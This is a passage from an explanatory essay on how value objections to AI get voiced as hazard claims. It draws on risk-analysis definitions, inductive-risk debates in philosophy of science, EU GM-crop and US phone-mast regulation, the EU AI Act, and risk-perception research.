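# Hazard claims and value disagreements in debates about AI

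## What separates a hazard claim from a value objection?

A hazard claim is a statement that some activity will or may cause a specified harm, for example that an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot will help someone brew a pathogen, or that a driverless taxi will run over a cyclist. Evidence can support or undermine it. A value objection rests on what is fair, worthwhile, beautiful or rightly governed, and it could stand even if everyone agreed about the facts. Some people object to AI because a company profits from novels it never paid for, because they can't stand AI-generated pictures, or because nobody elected the people who build the systems. People often voice value objections as hazard claims, and their opponents then argue about the hazard without addressing the underlying objection.

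AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. AI ethics is work and advocacy centred on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated power. Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI faster and that most proposed restrictions do more harm than good. People in all three camps make hazard claims. Accelerationists, for example, argue that if a cure arrives five years late, some patients will die waiting for it. People in all three camps also hold values they would keep even if they lost the factual argument.

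### One sentence, taken apart

The sentence "AI data centres should be stopped because they waste water" relies on a fact, how many litres a given data centre draws today, and on a forecast of how much planned ones will draw. It also relies on two causal beliefs, that the water a data centre takes leaves less for nearby farms and homes, and that halting construction would leave them more. The word "waste" brings in a definition. Water that evaporates while cooling a server is wasted only if what the server does is worth less than the water, and few people would say that a hospital laundry wastes water, however much it uses. "Should be stopped" expresses a value, either that the town's claim on the water comes before the company's or that the benefit doesn't justify the loss.

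A hydrologist can measure the litres, model the aquifer and put error bars on the forecast. The same hydrologist has no special standing on whether chatbots are worth the water. Someone who thinks them worthless will call any amount of cooling water waste, and will go on doing so if the company installs a system that uses a hundredth as much. (Whether actual opponents of data centres reason like this is an empirical question, and the example doesn't settle it.)

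### Hazard, risk and harm

Risk analysts have had trouble defining their terms. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, retells a story that the risk researcher Stan Kaplan told the Society for Risk Analysis in 1996. When the society was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author define the word in his own way, as long as he explained his definition clearly.

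Regulators and engineers use a fairly stable pair of definitions. A hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of who objects to it. The risk lexicon from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines it as "a potential source of harm" and applies the term to products, substances, premises and activities. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), adopts both definitions from safety engineering. A frayed cable is a hazard even when the power is off, but the risk depends on who might touch it and when. Some analysts define risk more specifically as the probability of a hazardous event multiplied by its impacts, a version mentioned on the United States Geological Survey's page *What is the difference between hazard and risk?*

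There is much less agreement on what counts as a harm. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by a large international panel, gives loss of life, injury, social disruption and environmental damage as examples. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only loss of life and injury, though the report still discusses labour market risks at length. OPSS counts economic loss as harm, and its definition can be read to include failure to deliver a benefit. On that reading, the accelerationist's complaint about late cures is a hazard claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the question of who decides which hazards belong in a safety case, which no definition settles.

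### Objections that outlast the facts

Value objections to AI come in roughly four kinds. Some concern distribution, or who gains and who loses. For example, a novelist objects that a company trained its model on her books and shares none of the revenue. Others concern labour, as when a translator objects that his job is now correcting machine drafts. Aesthetic objections are to things people find ugly, fake or degrading. A family might be appalled to learn that a chatbot wrote the eulogy, even though every word was true. The fourth kind concerns control. A citizen may think that a few companies should not set the rules for a system that a billion people consult, even if the rules are good.

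None of these objections is less important than a hazard claim. People defend the secret ballot, for example, for reasons other than the injuries it prevents. Even laws written in terms of risk protect things that can't be measured by counting injuries. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Union's AI law defines risk as engineers do, by probability and severity, and then applies that definition to fundamental rights, including human dignity, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The law also lists democracy and the rule of law among the things AI might damage.

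Job loss prompts both hazard claims and value objections. "Half the call-centre jobs in this city will go within five years" is a forecast of harm that anyone can check in five years. "The people who lose those jobs should not bear the cost of everyone else's cheaper phone bills" is a claim about fairness, and the number of jobs lost would not settle it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unemployment insurance and reskilling among the possible responses to labour market risks. These measures address much of the forecast harm, but they do little for a translator who still has a job and a salary and thinks that something worth having has been lost.

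The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman made the mismatch between the two sorts of objection famous. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, Sandman (1994) put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that differences in harm account for about four percent of the variance in concern. He explains this with the formula in the title. Experts respond to hazard, by which he means roughly the expected toll of death and damage (closer to what an engineer calls risk), while the public responds to outrage. Outrage depends on whether people chose the exposure, whether they can control it, whether the burden falls fairly and whether the agency in charge is honest with them. One of the points in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (Sandman, 1991) is that both hazard and outrage are "legitimate and important".

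The formula is useful for describing how people behave, but it causes trouble as a definition of risk. If unfairness is part of risk, someone can truthfully call a harmless but unfair project risky, and a listener can't tell from the word whether the project needs an engineer or a mediator. Limiting "risk" to probability and severity loses nothing, since people can still weigh outrage under its own name.

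### Disguise

A disguised value objection is a value objection stated as a hazard claim, and the objector would keep the position even if the hazard claim proved false. It takes three forms. In a pretext, the speaker knows that the stated reason is not the real one. For example, an executive may warn legislators that a rival's model endangers the public while worrying only about market share. In a rationalisation, the speaker sincerely mistakes the stated reason for the real one. An illustrator may believe that she objects to image generators because of the electricity they use, then find that she dislikes them just as much once they run on solar power. With a mixed motive, both reasons are real. A taxi driver may oppose driverless cars because he fears for pedestrians and for his own income, and may not know which fear would be enough by itself to keep him opposed.

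The same goes for people who want fewer restrictions. An investor who says that licensing rules will cause deaths by delaying medical AI may not believe it, may have talked himself into it because he dislikes regulators, or may care about both the patients and his returns. In each case the hazard claim might still be true, just as the executive's rival may really have released something dangerous.

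Rationalisation is the hardest form to spot, for the speaker as well as for others. In the Holmes Report's *Risk Perception* (1992), a trade article on public relations, Sandman observes that in most risk controversies people "do misperceive the hazard; they also feel outraged", and that we need to work out which causes which. Better data ought to calm people whose misperception caused their outrage, but it won't persuade people whose outrage came first, and they will probably repeat the complaint with a different number. Sandman later included bringing unacknowledged concerns to the surface among the strategies he recommended to risk managers, which makes sense only if many concerns start out unacknowledged.

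### The action threshold

A little arithmetic shows how two people can agree on every fact and still want opposite policies. Suppose a government can restrict some use of AI at a cost *C*, which covers everything the restriction gives up: profits, convenience, delayed medicines, lost freedom. Without the restriction, a harm of size *L* will happen with probability *p*. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that the restriction prevents the harm completely. Then restricting costs *C* for certain, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Anyone who wants the smaller expected loss will restrict when

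*pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is that person's action threshold, the probability of harm above which a restriction seems worth its cost.

The reasoning is the same as in ordinary betting. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) applies it to a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If the man thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and he would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as he would dislike a soaking, he should skate. If the water is deep enough to drown in, he should stay ashore, even though he thinks the ice is just as likely to hold.

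Now take four people considering the same restriction. All of them put its cost at 1.

| | Probability *p* | Loss *L* | Threshold *C*/*L* | Expected loss *pL* | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 50 | 2% | 2.5 | Restrict |
| Ben | 5% | 10 | 10% | 0.5 | Don't restrict |
| Carl | 1% | 50 | 2% | 0.5 | Don't restrict |
| Dina | 20% | 10 | 10% | 2.0 | Restrict |

Asha and Ben disagree about policy but not about any fact. Both put the probability of harm at 5%, which is above her threshold and below his. Asha and Carl also disagree about policy, but they share a threshold and differ only on how likely the harm is. Ben and Carl vote the same way and even arrive at the same expected loss, but their shared position doesn't show that Ben differs from Asha about what matters and Carl differs from her about the evidence.

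The difference shows when the evidence changes. If a study convinced everyone that the true figure is 5%, Carl would switch to supporting the restriction, and Dina would switch to opposing it because 5% is below her threshold. Asha and Ben would keep their positions. A commentator who had classed the four as two pro-safety people and two sceptics would be unable to explain this.

*L* combines a quantity (how many people the harm would hurt, and how badly) with a judgement of how much that matters. For Asha and Ben to disagree only about values, they must agree on the whole description of the harm and differ in how bad they think it is. If Asha's *L* is higher because she expects more victims, they disagree about a fact. *C*, what the restriction gives up, also combines a quantity with a judgement, and accelerationists often disagree with everyone else about it. A person who accepts Asha's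 *p* and *L* but puts *C* six times higher has a threshold of 12% and will oppose the restriction. If a restriction prevents only half the expected harm, every threshold in the table doubles, so people can also disagree about the factual question of how well the policy works.

Some objections don't fit the arithmetic. The novelist whose books went into the training data isn't predicting anything, so there is no *p* to estimate. Objections about distribution concern who suffers the loss and who pays the cost, which a single *L* for all of society doesn't show. An analyst can expand *L* to include unfairness, but then even a correct forecast of the physical damage isn't enough to determine *L*.

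### Values inside the evidence

So far *p* has seemed to be a number that scientists can supply without making value judgments, but philosophers of science have argued over that view since the middle of the last century. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists make such judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. People want much more assurance before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not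 start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Policymakers face a version of this risk when they must act on AI before strong evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which they risk useless regulation if they move early and serious harm if they wait.

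Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. For example, if the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, a physician about to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability, and the physician and the vet should each decide according to what is at stake. In the terms of the table above, experts supply *p* and everyone supplies their own *C*/*L*.

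Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that anyone who announces a probability of 5% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including ones about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confirmation.

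Rudner's rejoinder seems weaker in practice than in theory. An expert who is unsure of the 5% can say "between 3% and 8%", and that may be precise enough, because the whole range is above Asha's threshold and below Ben's. A range isn't enough when it straddles somebody's threshold, because then the choice of how wide to make it can decide the policy. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's argument but rescues his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by looking at the form in which they must report their results. Form could matter because a minister who wants to hear "low", "medium" or "high" obliges the adviser to round, and rounding up hurts different people from rounding down.

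A more damaging reply to Jeffrey concerns what happens before anyone states a probability. Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that inductive risk enters when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main case is a 1978 cancer study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists have evaluated the same rat liver slides three times: the original team, Robert Squire for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and, in 1990, a panel of seven that a contractor assembled at the paper industry's request. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven panellists couldn't agree even with a new classification system, and resorted to majority voting. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their re-evaluation.

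A pathologist who calls a borderline lesion harmless risks weak regulation and sick people, while one who calls it cancer risks needless expense for industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here it couldn't, because visible toxic damage to the livers revealed which rats had been heavily dosed. Interpreting the results raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. With about fifty female rats in each group, the study could not have detected an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose might mean the dose was safe or the study was too small. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set acceptable levels about a hundred times higher than countries, such as the United States, that assumed there was none.

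This seriously weakens the idea that *p* is free of values, but it doesn't make the slides mean whatever anyone likes. A partial remedy is to publish all three counts and the rule for borderline cases, so that readers who fear the other mistake more can redo the calculation. Douglas limits the argument to cases where the uncertainty is substantial and an error has foreseeable consequences outside the laboratory. Forecasts about advanced AI meet both conditions.

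Even if every slide were clear and every death correctly recorded, somebody would still have to decide what to divide the deaths by. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (Slovic, 1999) gives the example of coal mining, which looks safer if analysts count deaths per ton of coal and more dangerous if they count deaths per miner. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a thousand miners dig a million tons in one year and ten of them die. Some years later, with better machines, five hundred miners dig two million tons and six die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from ten to three, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from ten to twelve. A minister who needs the coal has good reason to use deaths per ton, while a miner's widow has good reason to use deaths per miner.

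Slovic concludes that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed". The mining example supports the narrower claim that choosing the measure is a value judgement, but the resulting figure is as objective as any other. The minister and the widow can check each other's arithmetic and will find it correct.

People who can choose how to measure risk can hide other considerations in the result. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" under the EU law. If companies may pick their own method for quantifying risk, they can pick one that puts their system in a lightly regulated class. Gasiola and colleagues also show that the law's risk levels reflect more than the probability and severity of harm. The law bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The permitted systems may intrude on workers just as much, but lawmakers judged that these purposes justified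 the intrusion.

Hazard claims and value objections involve different questions, but the two can be separated only once the disputants have settled which harm they mean, over what period, how to measure it, and how to treat doubtful cases. Values properly inform each of these choices. After that, whether the harm will happen, or how often, doesn't depend on what anyone wants to be true. Douglas draws the same limit, arguing that values may govern how much proof to demand, given the consequences of a mistake, but that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. A resident worried about her well may fairly insist on a stricter study than the data centre's owner would pay for. If that study finds the aquifer unaffected, her hazard claim loses its support, though she may still object to the building because of her values.

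## Why do people state value objections as risks?

One reason is that the officials who can stop a project may be allowed to consider only its risks. A farmer may find genetically modified (GM) maize unnatural or resent depending on a foreign seed company, but a food safety agency won't act on either objection. He is more likely to succeed with a study of the maize's effects on butterflies. Another reason is that everyone opposes harm, so a person who alleges harm needn't defend a value that others might reject.

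### Bans that had to be about safety

The European dispute over GM crops shows how the first incentive affects governments. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may restrict farm imports to protect human, animal or plant health only if the restriction has a scientific basis. Yet according to *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004), European opposition had little to do with measured risk. In many European countries, most people surveyed said they wouldn't buy GM food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. They distrusted the motives of the multinational companies selling it, wanted more open decision-making, and worried about what would happen to European farming and landscapes. Under the trade rules, none of these concerns could justify a restriction.

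European Union law left almost as little room for value objections. Roger's *In the Public Interest* observes that the European Commission has always confined its decisions on GM crops to safety. Once the EU had authorised a crop, a member state could invoke a "safeguard clause" to keep it out, but only by presenting new information that the crop endangered health or the environment.

Nine states used the clause to ban MON810, an insecticide-producing maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Mampuys reports in a thesis chapter on GM regulation that assessors judged most of the safeguard claims scientifically unfounded, yet every ban stayed in place. The EU also kept treating the opposition as if it came from missing information. It demanded more data from companies, introduced labels, set thresholds for accidental mixing and limited approvals to ten years. These measures did not produce agreement.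 Between 2003 and 2018, member states reached the majority required to authorise a GM crop only once.

### What happened when the rule changed

In 2015 the EU changed what a government had to say to refuse GM crops. It conceded in the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) that national concerns about growing them "do not only relate to" safety. The directive gives states two ways to refuse.

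While an application is pending, a state can ask the company to leave its territory out, without giving a reason. For six months in 2015, states could make the same request about crops that the EU had already approved or was still considering. The territory is excluded unless the company insists on its original plan within thirty days. If it does, the state can impose its own ban, but it must give reasons. The European Union directive lists town planning, land use, socioeconomic impacts and agricultural policy among the acceptable ones, and the preamble adds cultural traditions. The reasons must not conflict with the EU's safety assessment, so a government that once had to claim a crop was dangerous now has to give a different reason.

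Nineteen of the twenty-eight member states asked for exclusion before the October deadline. *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*, from the British farmers' union (NFU), shows that Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and Britain only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The nineteen include all nine states that had banned MON810 on safety grounds and ten that had not. This suggests that the old rule led some states to present their objections as safety concerns and others not to voice theirs at all.

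All nineteen states used the route that requires no reasons, but this is only weak evidence that their safety arguments had been a pretext. A government that sincerely feared the maize would have used it too, since it was quick and required no scientific file. The companies didn't object, so none of the nineteen had to write its reasons down. When researchers asked about motives, according to Mampuys, governments mentioned their country's "green image", public opinion and distrust of the technology, but also environmental worries. Some said they had no particular objection and wanted more time.

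A vote in January 2017 offered a better test. The Commission asked member states to authorise two new GM crops and renew the authorisation of MON810, after a favourable safety assessment of all three. States that had opted out had already kept the crops off their own fields, so a government that had used safety only as cover could have let its neighbours plant them. Most of these states still abstained or voted against, while Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands voted in favour. The Dutch government separated its value objection from the hazard claim: it kept the crops out of its own territory but voted to authorise them because it accepted the safety assessment.

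The other governments may still have doubted that the crops were safe, or they may have been voting to please the public at home. One study that Mampuys cites found that public opinion influenced ministers' votes on GM crops more than party politics or industry interests did. The official reasons for voting no or abstaining have included negative public opinion, possible damage to the national food industry, and gaps in the long-term data. Governments could evidently be open about their non-scientific reasons because a vote counts without a scientific justification.

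These governments also gave up little by opting out. None of the five countries that grew GM maize opted out, and the US Department of Agriculture expected no change in the fields, as World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation* reported. The episode is therefore little evidence of what these governments would have given up for their values, but it shows that their opposition could persist without an official finding, or even an allegation, of danger.

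### Phone masts

American law on phone masts gives people the opposite incentive. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids state and local governments from using the environmental effects of radio emissions as grounds for regulating where wireless facilities are placed, as long as the emissions meet federal limits. Courts have interpreted environmental effects to include effects on health. A town can still refuse a mast because it would be ugly, if it puts the refusal in writing and has substantial evidence. A mother who fears that a mast will give her children cancer therefore has a reason to object to its appearance instead.

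Judges know about this. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the town of Oyster Bay, New York, to grant AT&T permits for its antennas. Most residents who spoke at the hearings were worried about health, which the town couldn't lawfully consider, and the few remarks about appearance were too general to justify refusing the permits.

Any resident who complained about the view out of fear of radiation was stating a hazard claim as a value objection, the reverse of stating a value objection as a risk. In both cases, people make the kind of objection that the rule allows. Someone who read only the official files might therefore wrongly conclude that Europeans were concerned about toxicology and Americans about the skyline.

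A rule of this kind also makes people's stated reasons less informative, and the fewer reasons it admits, the less a listener can infer from hearing one. Suppose that a hundred people object to a project, forty mainly because they fear harm and sixty mainly because of their values. If the committee can act only on safety, all hundred will talk about safety. A listener who hears one of them do so learns nothing about that person's main motive, because the chance that it is fear of harm is still 40%. Now suppose that the committee can act on any ground, and that all forty who mainly fear harm but only fifteen of the others talk about safety. Then forty of the fifty-five people who talk about safety, or 73%, mainly fear harm. The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

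### Who does the translating

In these examples, the objectors themselves choose to present a value objection as a risk. The sociologist Brian Wynne puts more of the responsibility on the institutions that receive the objection. Wynne (2006) argues in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* that what people call public rejection of science is usually rejection of value-based commitments that scientists and officials have misrepresented as settled by science alone.

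Wynne's main example is nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts defined its risk as the risk of death from the radiation that power stations routinely release, and by that measure nuclear power was less risky than driving a car. They concluded that opponents had misunderstood the science. But opponents were also asking about uranium mining, waste that would last for millennia, nuclear weapons, civil liberties, and how many more stations would follow the first. *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (Wynne, 2008) argues more generally that calling a controversy a "risk issue" assumes that people are concerned only about risk, which implies that anyone who disagrees with the experts must either be ignorant of the risk science or reject it.

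The people who record an objection may be the ones who confuse values with risks. A resident may tell a public meeting openly that she doesn't trust the company and doesn't want the plant, only for the official summary to say that she has an exaggerated perception of radiation risk. However, Wynne's list mixes two kinds of omission. Civil liberties are largely a matter of values, but mining accidents and leaking waste are ordinary hazards that the experts had left out. Some of the opponents needed a wider risk assessment more than a debate about values.

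Sarewitz explains why all sides accept having value objections stated as risks. Research on a complicated problem produces so many sound findings that people with opposed values can each assemble a respectable set of facts, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". Each side hopes that the facts, or the gaps in them, will favour its position, and each wants the authority of seeming neutral. Conservatives and liberals both do this. In the United States, conservatives tended to say that the science was good enough to go ahead with a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while liberals tended to say that it was good enough to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The trade rules on GM food fit the pattern too, because their requirement to argue about science hides a preference for open markets, which is an economic value.

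Sarewitz wants people to argue about values first, through politics, and to bring in science once they have agreed on some goals. His model is the 2000 American presidential election. A newspaper-sponsored recount found that either candidate could have won Florida, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. Courts ended the dispute in thirty-six days without establishing the true count, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

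The account probably underrates what research can settle. One of Sarewitz's examples of facts available to both sides is a mismatch between surface temperature records and those from satellites and weather balloons, which gave people who doubted global warming something credible to cite. They lost that argument when a 2006 US government review found that scientists had corrected the errors in the satellite and balloon data that caused the discrepancy in the global figures. But the political dispute continued after the mismatch was resolved, as Sarewitz had predicted.

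When officials treat disputes about values as technical, they also limit who can take part. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that scientific debates are often open only to people with credentials. A dairy farmer has as much right as anyone to an opinion about what the countryside is for, but she can't easily challenge a gene-flow model.

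### What AI law takes on with the word "risk"

Lawmakers have chosen the risk model for AI as well. The legal scholar Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that this choice brings "policy baggage" from the fields where the model developed. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it, so it has trouble accommodating the view that nobody should use it. It works best on harms that officials can count. It weighs harms and benefits across whole populations, so a large benefit to many can outweigh a grave injury to a few, and it often provides no compensation for the injured. It can also hide policy decisions inside technical ones. For example, regulators settled on a factor of one hundred to convert animal test results into a safe dose for humans, which looks like a scientific result but was mostly a judgement about how careful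 to be.

In Kaminski's account, people try to avoid danger, but they take on a risk for the sake of a benefit. An opponent who calls a system risky therefore concedes something, because she invites the question of how much risk would be acceptable, and she may think that no amount would be.

The EU's AI Act is the largest test of these claims. It became law in 2024. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most AI unrestricted. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

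Suppose a job applicant believes no machine should decide who gets an interview. The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and make sure a human can oversee the system. It may then sell the software. None of these steps requires the supplier to address the applicant's objection. If she says the software marks down women over fifty, however, she has named a risk to a fundamental right, and the supplier has to deal with it. The Act thus gives her a reason to complain about bias even if her objection to machines deciding is the one she cares about. How many people respond to this incentive is unknown. If the supplier then corrects the software, her complaint has succeeded, but a machine still decides who gets an interview.

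Kaminski's doubts about measurement apply especially to fundamental rights. The draft that Kaminski examined required companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and the final Act kept the requirement. A company can choose a threshold for how often its software wrongly rejects qualified women, but it is much less clear what the threshold would be for an insult to someone's dignity.

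In other respects, the final law fits the criticism less well. It gives people a right to complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation, although it sets up no compensation scheme. Lawmakers also didn't assume that every system can be repaired. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters, and making the score more accurate would not make this legal. The Commission says the banned practices pose an "unacceptable risk". For social scoring, this is a value judgement in the vocabulary of product safety, but lawmakers made it in public and anyone can read it.

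Kaminski accepts that the risk model may be a good enough fit for AI, and doesn't conclude that governments should abandon it. Tort law, the main alternative for people seeking redress, often fails them when the harm is small, cumulative or hard to trace to one company. Kaminski recommends knowing what the risk model leaves out and correcting for it.

### Everyone is against harm

The second incentive works even where no rule restricts what people can say. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, an essay by Alberto Romero, borrows the term "valence issue" from political science for a question on which the whole electorate takes the same side. No party campaigns for more crime or less clean water. Romero points out that someone who attacks AI over copyright may have to debate fair use, and someone who attacks it on economic grounds may have to debate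 productivity and jobs. Someone who says that AI wastes clean water faces no opponent who is in favour of wasting it. (The idea doesn't depend on whether that particular charge is true.)

Romero infers this from the argument's popularity and from conversations with acquaintances, but doesn't test it. It is still plausible, and it should apply to anyone who wants to persuade strangers. Some listeners will disagree with an accelerationist who believes that people should be free to build what they like, but none will want patients to die waiting for a cure, so he has a reason to warn about those deaths instead. A harm that everyone opposes can also unite people who would never agree on why they dislike a project, or who stand to profit from stopping it.

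Stating a value objection as a risk replaces an argument about values with one about facts, which the objector may lose. Suppose a novelist's real grievance is the unpaid use of her books, but she says instead that the company's data centre is draining a river. Someone can measure the river. If it turns out to be full, she has lost an argument she didn't need to have, and listeners may trust her less when she returns to the books.

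### When "risk" is the right word

Neither incentive shows that a given person who talks about risk means something else. People with several honest reasons naturally lead with the one their audience can act on. "Risk" is also often the most accurate word, including for things that people value for reasons other than safety. An organic farmer may lose the premium on her crop if pollen from a neighbour's GM maize reaches it, and that event has a probability and a price. The chance that hiring software will reject a qualified woman because of her sex is also a risk in the strict sense, and describing it as one makes it possible to check whether a correction has worked.

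The case for risk language is even stronger when a technology is new. Someone who fears that people will lose control of advanced AI can't point to a past injury on that scale. Kaminski notes that complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few enormous ones, and that nobody can predict exactly what the enormous ones will be. A person worried about those has little choice but to talk about what might happen and how bad it would be. A listener who insisted on hearing the "real" objection would be making the mistake that Wynne found in the nuclear experts, who decided for other people what those people were worried about.

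## How do values shape what people believe is dangerous?

In the 1970s, nuclear experts assumed they knew what worried their opponents, while the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. For *Rating the Risks*, they gave four groups a list of thirty activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming and food colouring. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, members of an organisation called the Active Club, and experts. Participants ranked the items from least to most risky, then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest-ranked item.

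The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list. The experts ranked it much lower, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the other groups did. The researchers could find estimates of yearly deaths for twenty-five of the items. The experts' scores correlated so closely with these estimates that the experts had apparently taken "risk" to mean the number of people killed. Lay people's scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

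### Dread and unfamiliarity

Part of the gap came from what people thought could go wrong. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an engineering assessment from the same decade, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any given year. (Prompt deaths exclude people who would die of cancer later, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

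The researchers also asked everyone to rate the thirty items on nine qualities, such as whether people choose the exposure, whether they can control it, and whether the harm comes at once or years later. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on all nine. Many of the ratings were correlated. Dangers that people were seen as facing voluntarily, for example, also tended to be rated as better understood and easier to control. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine qualities to two. Researchers usually call one dread, which is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and horrifying. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

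Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores.

The model fits almost perfectly only when ratings are averaged. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls its explanatory power a statistical illusion, because Slovic and colleagues averaged the ratings across people before analysing them. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. If half of a group rates a hazard 20 and the other half rates it 180, a model that predicts 100 matches the average exactly but is wrong about every individual. For individual ratings, the model explains only about 20% of the variance. It improves considerably if researchers also ask how unnatural a hazard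 seems, and calling a hazard unnatural sounds more like a value objection than a forecast of injury.

The evidence for the well-known contrast between expert and public judgments of risk is also limited. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, report that only one earlier study had checked whether experts judged the size of risks more accurately, and its experts were a mixed group of fifteen people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies that compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Social and demographic factors could explain some of the apparent differences.

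Experts may also have picked their field partly because it didn't frighten them. Sjöberg's *Risk perception and credibility* describes a study of Swedish high school pupils in which those preparing for university science and technology were much less worried about nuclear power than the others, although they had no expert knowledge yet. A nuclear engineer may therefore have been calm about nuclear power before she trained. This makes her calm weaker evidence that her calculations are right, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

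### Dangers that suit a way of life

Dread helps to explain why people fear nuclear power more than swimming, but not why two neighbours who have read the same newspaper disagree about nuclear power. In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that such disagreements arise because people notice dangers that discredit conduct their group disapproves of, and overlook dangers that would discredit their own way of life. The review article *Cultural Theory and Risk* accordingly describes judgements of danger as part of a debate about justice, blame and responsibility.

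Mary Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions, which she called "grid" and "group". Grid is the extent to which rank, sex, age or family determines what a person may do. Group is the extent to which people depend on one another and act together. The combinations give four types:

| Type | Grid | Group | Attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | Strong | Fears disorder and deviance; doubts environmental warnings, which imply that the people in charge are incompetent |
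| Egalitarian | Low | Strong | Believes environmental warnings readily, because commerce and industry seem to be sources of injustice |
| Individualist | Low | Weak | Doubts environmental warnings, because they would justify restricting trade and industry |
| Fatalist | High | Weak | Expects precautions to be futile |

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky thought that people hold their beliefs about danger because those beliefs help their way of life survive. Social scientists have found this hard to accept because, even if a belief is useful to a group, that doesn't explain how individual members come to hold it.

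The theory also did poorly in surveys. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, built scales for the types from existing questions on topics such as business regulation, poverty and the discipline of young people. Sjöberg points out in *World Views* that Dake did not report how reliable the scales were. Later researchers often found that answers within a scale were only weakly correlated, and that some people scored high as both hierarchists and egalitarians. The theory makes no clear prediction for such people.

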